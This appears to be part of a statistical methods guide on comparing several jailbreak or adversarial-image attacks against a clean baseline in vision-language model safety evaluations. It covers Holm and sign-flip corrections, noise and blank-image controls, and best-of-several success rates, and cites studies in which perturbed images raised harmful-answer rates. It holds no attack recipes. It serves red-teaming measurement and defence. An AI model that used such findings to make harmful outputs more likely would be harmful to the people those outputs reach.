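In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one false alarm occurred in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected if the tests were independent.

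More clean answers per item weaken the link between the comparisons. If the evaluators average $K$ clean answers, the correlation drops to $1/(K+1)$. A standard rule for comparing $m$ treatments with one control is to give the control $\sqrt{m}$ times as many runs as each treatment, which means about two clean answers per item for five attacks. (One attacked answer minus the average of two clean ones is generally not symmetric around zero, so sign flips are no longer exact. Shuffling each item's three answers among the conditions is.)

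### Three ways to correct five p-values

Suppose the five attacks give the following results.

| Attack | Split | Exact p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Joint sign-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–0 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 10–1 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.327 | 0.131 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 6–1 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.131 | 0.125 |

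Three attacks are significant without a correction. The *Bonferroni* correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here 5, and only attack 1 stays below 0.05. The correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

*Holm's* correction multiplies the lowest p-value by 5, the next by 4, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Once attack 1 passes, either it was a false alarm, and another one doesn't change the family-wise count, or at most four of the null hypotheses can be true. Attack 2 now passes as well, with an adjusted p-value of 0.047. Holm makes no more assumptions than Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values.

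An adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it in the order, so attack 5 gets the same adjusted value as the previous attack, 0.131, although its own p-value is 0.125. Ties like this are common. In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine language models, three comparisons had the same adjusted p-value of 0.065.

Both corrections allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. The *joint sign-flip method* uses the dependence in the data, so it needs the results for each item. In the invented data, five items turned harmful under all five attacks, and every other change happened under only one attack. The method has five steps:

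1. For each attack, divide the net change by the square root of the number of discordant pairs. This gives 3.0, 2.7, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9.
2. Toss one coin per item. On tails, reverse the signs of that item's differences for all five attacks together, which preserves the overlap between attacks.
3. Recompute the five statistics and keep the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this many times. The adjusted p-value for attack 1 is the share of repetitions in which the largest statistic is at least 3.0.
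5. Drop attack 1, use the largest of the remaining four statistics for attack 2, and continue in the same way. As with Holm, adjusted p-values can't fall along the way.

Attack 1 gets 0.009 instead of 0.020. Most of this gain comes from attacks that can hardly ever produce a statistic as large as 3.0. Attack 5 changed only seven answers, so its statistic can't exceed 2.6, but Bonferroni and Holm still count it as a full test. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a study of word order, describes the same problem with language families. A family with a single language can't have a p-value below 0.5, yet it makes Holm's correction stricter for all the others. The paper uses *minP* methods, which follow the steps above but take the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic.

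With a shared baseline, the joint flips are only approximate. If harmful answers are rare, a harmful clean answer with five safe attacked ones is much more common than a safe clean answer with five harmful attacked ones, but the joint flips give both patterns equal probability.

### The cost on 40 pairs

Without a correction, six changes in the same direction, with none in reverse, are enough for significance. With five attacks, Holm's first threshold is 0.01, and the exact test requires at least eight changes towards harm and none in reverse. With ten attacks, it requires nine. On 40 pairs, eight such changes amount to a 20-point rise. The mid-p test requires one fewer change in each case. To keep 80% power to detect the 17.5-point rise at a threshold of 0.01, the evaluators would need about 102 pairs instead of 69.

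A correction can also make significance impossible. *Language Unalignability* (2026) made sixteen comparisons, each based on nine language models. A sign-flip test on nine differences can't give a p-value below 2/512, and correcting for sixteen comparisons by multiplying by 16 raises that minimum to 0.0625. Since no comparison could reach significance, the paper reports estimates, intervals, effect sizes and the number of models that agree on the direction. An attack study with nine images and sixteen comparisons would have the same problem.

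Arawjo simulated eleven strategies for handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, in evaluations that compare every pair among 3 to 20 conditions. For yes-or-no outcomes, Holm had an average family-wise error rate of 2.3% and separated the best condition from all others 21.9% of the time. Two more complicated methods did so about one percentage point more often. Romano-Wolf, which estimates the dependence between tests by bootstrapping, reached 22.8% with an error rate of 3.5%. Westfall-Young, a permutation method close to the joint sign flips, reached 22.9%, but its error rate rose to 6.9% with 50 items.

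Arawjo recommends using no statistics with fewer than 15 items, Shaffer's procedure with 15 to 29, and Romano-Wolf with 30 or more. If any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Shaffer's procedure is the safer choice whatever the number of items. This exception would apply to a model with four harmful answers in 40 clean runs.

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's when evaluators compare every pair of conditions. If A and B differ, C can't equal both, so fewer null hypotheses can still be true. When evaluators compare each attack only with the clean baseline, any combination of attacks might work, so Shaffer's procedure gives the same result as Holm's. Holm's procedure seems a sensible default for a few dozen prompt-image pairs.

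Confidence intervals also need to be wider if all of them are to contain their true values in 95% of studies. Arawjo recommends the *Šidák* correction, which raises the level of each interval to $0.95^{1/5}$, or about 99%, when there are five. The Bonett-Price interval for attack 4, which has the same split as the running example, then grows from (0.6, 32.7) to (−4.4, 37.7) points. In the simulations, joint coverage averaged at least 95% for every sample size and type of data, but fell to 89.7% in the worst setting.

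### Which tests to count

The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluators made, including those they don't report. Chandrahas highlighted eight comparisons between neighbours in a ranking but corrected for all 36 pairs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) instead declared ten comparisons with rival models as its main family, corrected those with Holm and reported the others as secondary. This is a good approach if the evaluators choose the main family before seeing the results.

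Researchers can also run fewer tests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which compares answers from language models and people, averages the models in a group and then forms one difference per prompt, so each group needs only one test. An attack study could average its attacks in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measures refusals of the same prompts under five different cues. It uses Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test that checks whether any of the conditions differ but doesn't identify which ones. This still left 24 tests for the harmful prompts and 24 for the benign ones, one for each combination of model and language, and the paper applied Holm's correction within each set.

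### Is attack A stronger than attack B?

Suppose attack A has a split of 10–2 against the clean run (p = 0.039) and attack B has 8–2 (p = 0.11). A raised the harmful-response rate by 20 points and B by 15, a difference of only two items. That is too little to conclude that A works and B doesn't, or even that A is stronger.

The evaluators should compare A and B directly on the same 40 items. If five items are harmful only under A and three only under B, the p-value is 0.73. The Bonett-Price interval for A's advantage runs from −9.9 to 19.4 points, so B could easily be the stronger attack. A lucky clean run can't distort this comparison, because subtracting the same clean outcome from both attacks leaves their difference unchanged. Detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 626 items if 20% of them were harmful under only one attack. Ranking five attacks takes ten such comparisons.

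The same caution applies to differences between models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an attack's images on 313 shared prompts. The success rate fell by 12 points for one of five models, which was significant after a Holm correction, and did not change significantly for the other four. The researchers rightly limit their conclusion to the one model, since the smallest effects they could reliably detect were about 6 to 10 points. To show that the models respond differently, they would need to test the difference between the models' effects.

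### What a clean baseline can't isolate

An attacked image differs from the clean one both in what the attacker designed and in having been changed at all. If any change of that size makes the model less cautious, someone who compares the attack only with the clean baseline will attribute to its design an effect that random noise would also have had.

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added plain random noise to the images and ran 1,200 prompts from a toxicity test. The share of toxic answers rose from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2-8B, from 57.7% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4-13B. The published rates don't allow a paired test. In an unpaired comparison, LLaVA's 2.4-point rise is only about 1.2 standard errors and could be chance, but MiniGPT-4's 9.3-point rise is almost five.

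Evaluators can separate the two explanations by adding a third condition, a harmless alteration such as random noise or a blur that is about the same size as the attack's. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), for example, ran every pair with the original image and a heavily blurred copy under identical settings.

In the invented example of 40 answers, suppose the noise control turns six answers harmful and two safe, which raises the harmful rate by 10 percentage points. The attack raises it by 17.5 points, 7.5 more than the noise. If six pairs are harmful only under the attack and three only under the control, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.51, so the study has no clear evidence that the attack raises the harmful rate more than noise does.

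When the baseline is text alone, a study should also include a blank or unrelated image as a control. Chen and colleagues did this on GPT-4o, where the same 313 prompts succeeded 1.3% of the time as text, 0.0% with an unrelated harmless image and 28.4% with one of the attacks. Simply attaching an image can't explain that rise. In the attachment study by Zhang and colleagues, a blank image made three models refuse more often. For models like those, a comparison with text alone would understate the effect of the attack's content.

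If an evaluator claims that an attack beats both the clean baseline and the control only when both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two tests need no correction. If either null hypothesis is true, the chance that both tests reject is at most 5%. A correction is needed when one significant result among several tests would be enough to support the claim.

### The strongest of five

Holm's correction adjusts p-values, but it doesn't correct the estimated effect of the attack with the largest estimate. Suppose five attacks each truly add 10 points to the rate of harmful answers, switching 15% of answers from safe to harmful and 5% from harmful to safe. On 40 pairs, each estimate has a standard error of 6.9 points. If the correlation between estimates is 0.5, the largest of the five will average 15.7 points. This bias is separate from the exaggeration caused by low power, because it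 occurs even when evaluators report the largest estimate regardless of its significance.

Evaluators can remove the bias by choosing the strongest attack on the first set of pairs, then running only that attack and the clean condition on new pairs. The single test on the new pairs needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Rerunning the winner on the same 40 pairs would address only the random variation in the model's answers, and the attack may also have won because those particular pairs suited it. If new pairs are too expensive, the evaluators should report all five results so that readers can see how close the other attacks came.

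### Items on which any attack succeeds

A safety team may care less about the average attack than about an attacker who tries all five and needs only one to work. In the table of five attacks, the average harmful-response rate is 38.5%, which is 18.5 points above the clean baseline, but 30 of the 40 items (75%) drew a harmful answer under at least one attack.

The clean rate of 20% comes from a single try per item. With five tries, it would still be 20% if the model always gave the same answer to the same input, but 67% if every item had an independent 20% chance of a harmful answer on each try. The attacks might therefore add 55 points or only 8. To find out which, the evaluators would have to run the clean condition five times. They could then label each item by whether any of its five answers was harmful, once for the attacks and once for the clean condition, and apply the usual sign test.

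Chouldechova and colleagues found that the best-of-several success rate can rise while the average rate barely changes. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 unaltered requests under 49 different generation settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily as the settings became more random. A paper that reports only the best-of-several rate can therefore make a setting look more dangerous even when its average answer is no worse.

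### One model for all conditions

With many conditions, separate tests become hard to manage. Mandujano Reyes fits a single *mixed model* to all the scores at once:

$$s_{icm}=\mu+\alpha_m+u_c+\delta_{ic}+\varepsilon_{icm}.$$

The score of item $i$ in cluster $c$ under condition $m$ is the sum of an overall mean $\mu$, a condition effect $\alpha_m$, a cluster effect $u_c$, an item effect $\delta_{ic}$ and a remainder. The model is "mixed" because it treats the conditions as fixed and the clusters and items as random draws. In the paper the conditions are language models, but attacks and a clean baseline could take their place. With two conditions and no clusters, the method reduces to the ordinary paired comparison.

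Mandujano Reyes applied a mixed model with item effects to six small language models, whose accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1% on 1,497 shared multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. An overall test showed that the models were not all equally good (p = 0.0005). Without the item effects, the same test gave a larger p-value of 0.013 because it ignored the pairing. In separate paired tests, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, and three of those remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. The mixed model also found two of those three but missed the third, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

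The result depends on including the right effects. A first version had an effect for each subject but none for each question, and its standard error for the difference between two models was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding question effects lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired tests.

In this statistical model, the cluster effect $u_c$ is the same in every condition, so it cancels when we subtract the clean baseline. It can represent an image that makes the tested model more cautious throughout, but not an image on which the attack works unusually well. Variation in how well the attack works from image to image is what made the results from 40 pairs on ten images so uncertain. To include it, the evaluators would have to add a random effect for each combination of attack and image, and ten images provide little data for estimating that effect. The formula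 also treats yes-or-no outcomes as continuous, so Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with a rank-based test or a logistic mixed model. For five attacks on 40 pairs, sign tests with Holm's correction are easier to check and assume less.
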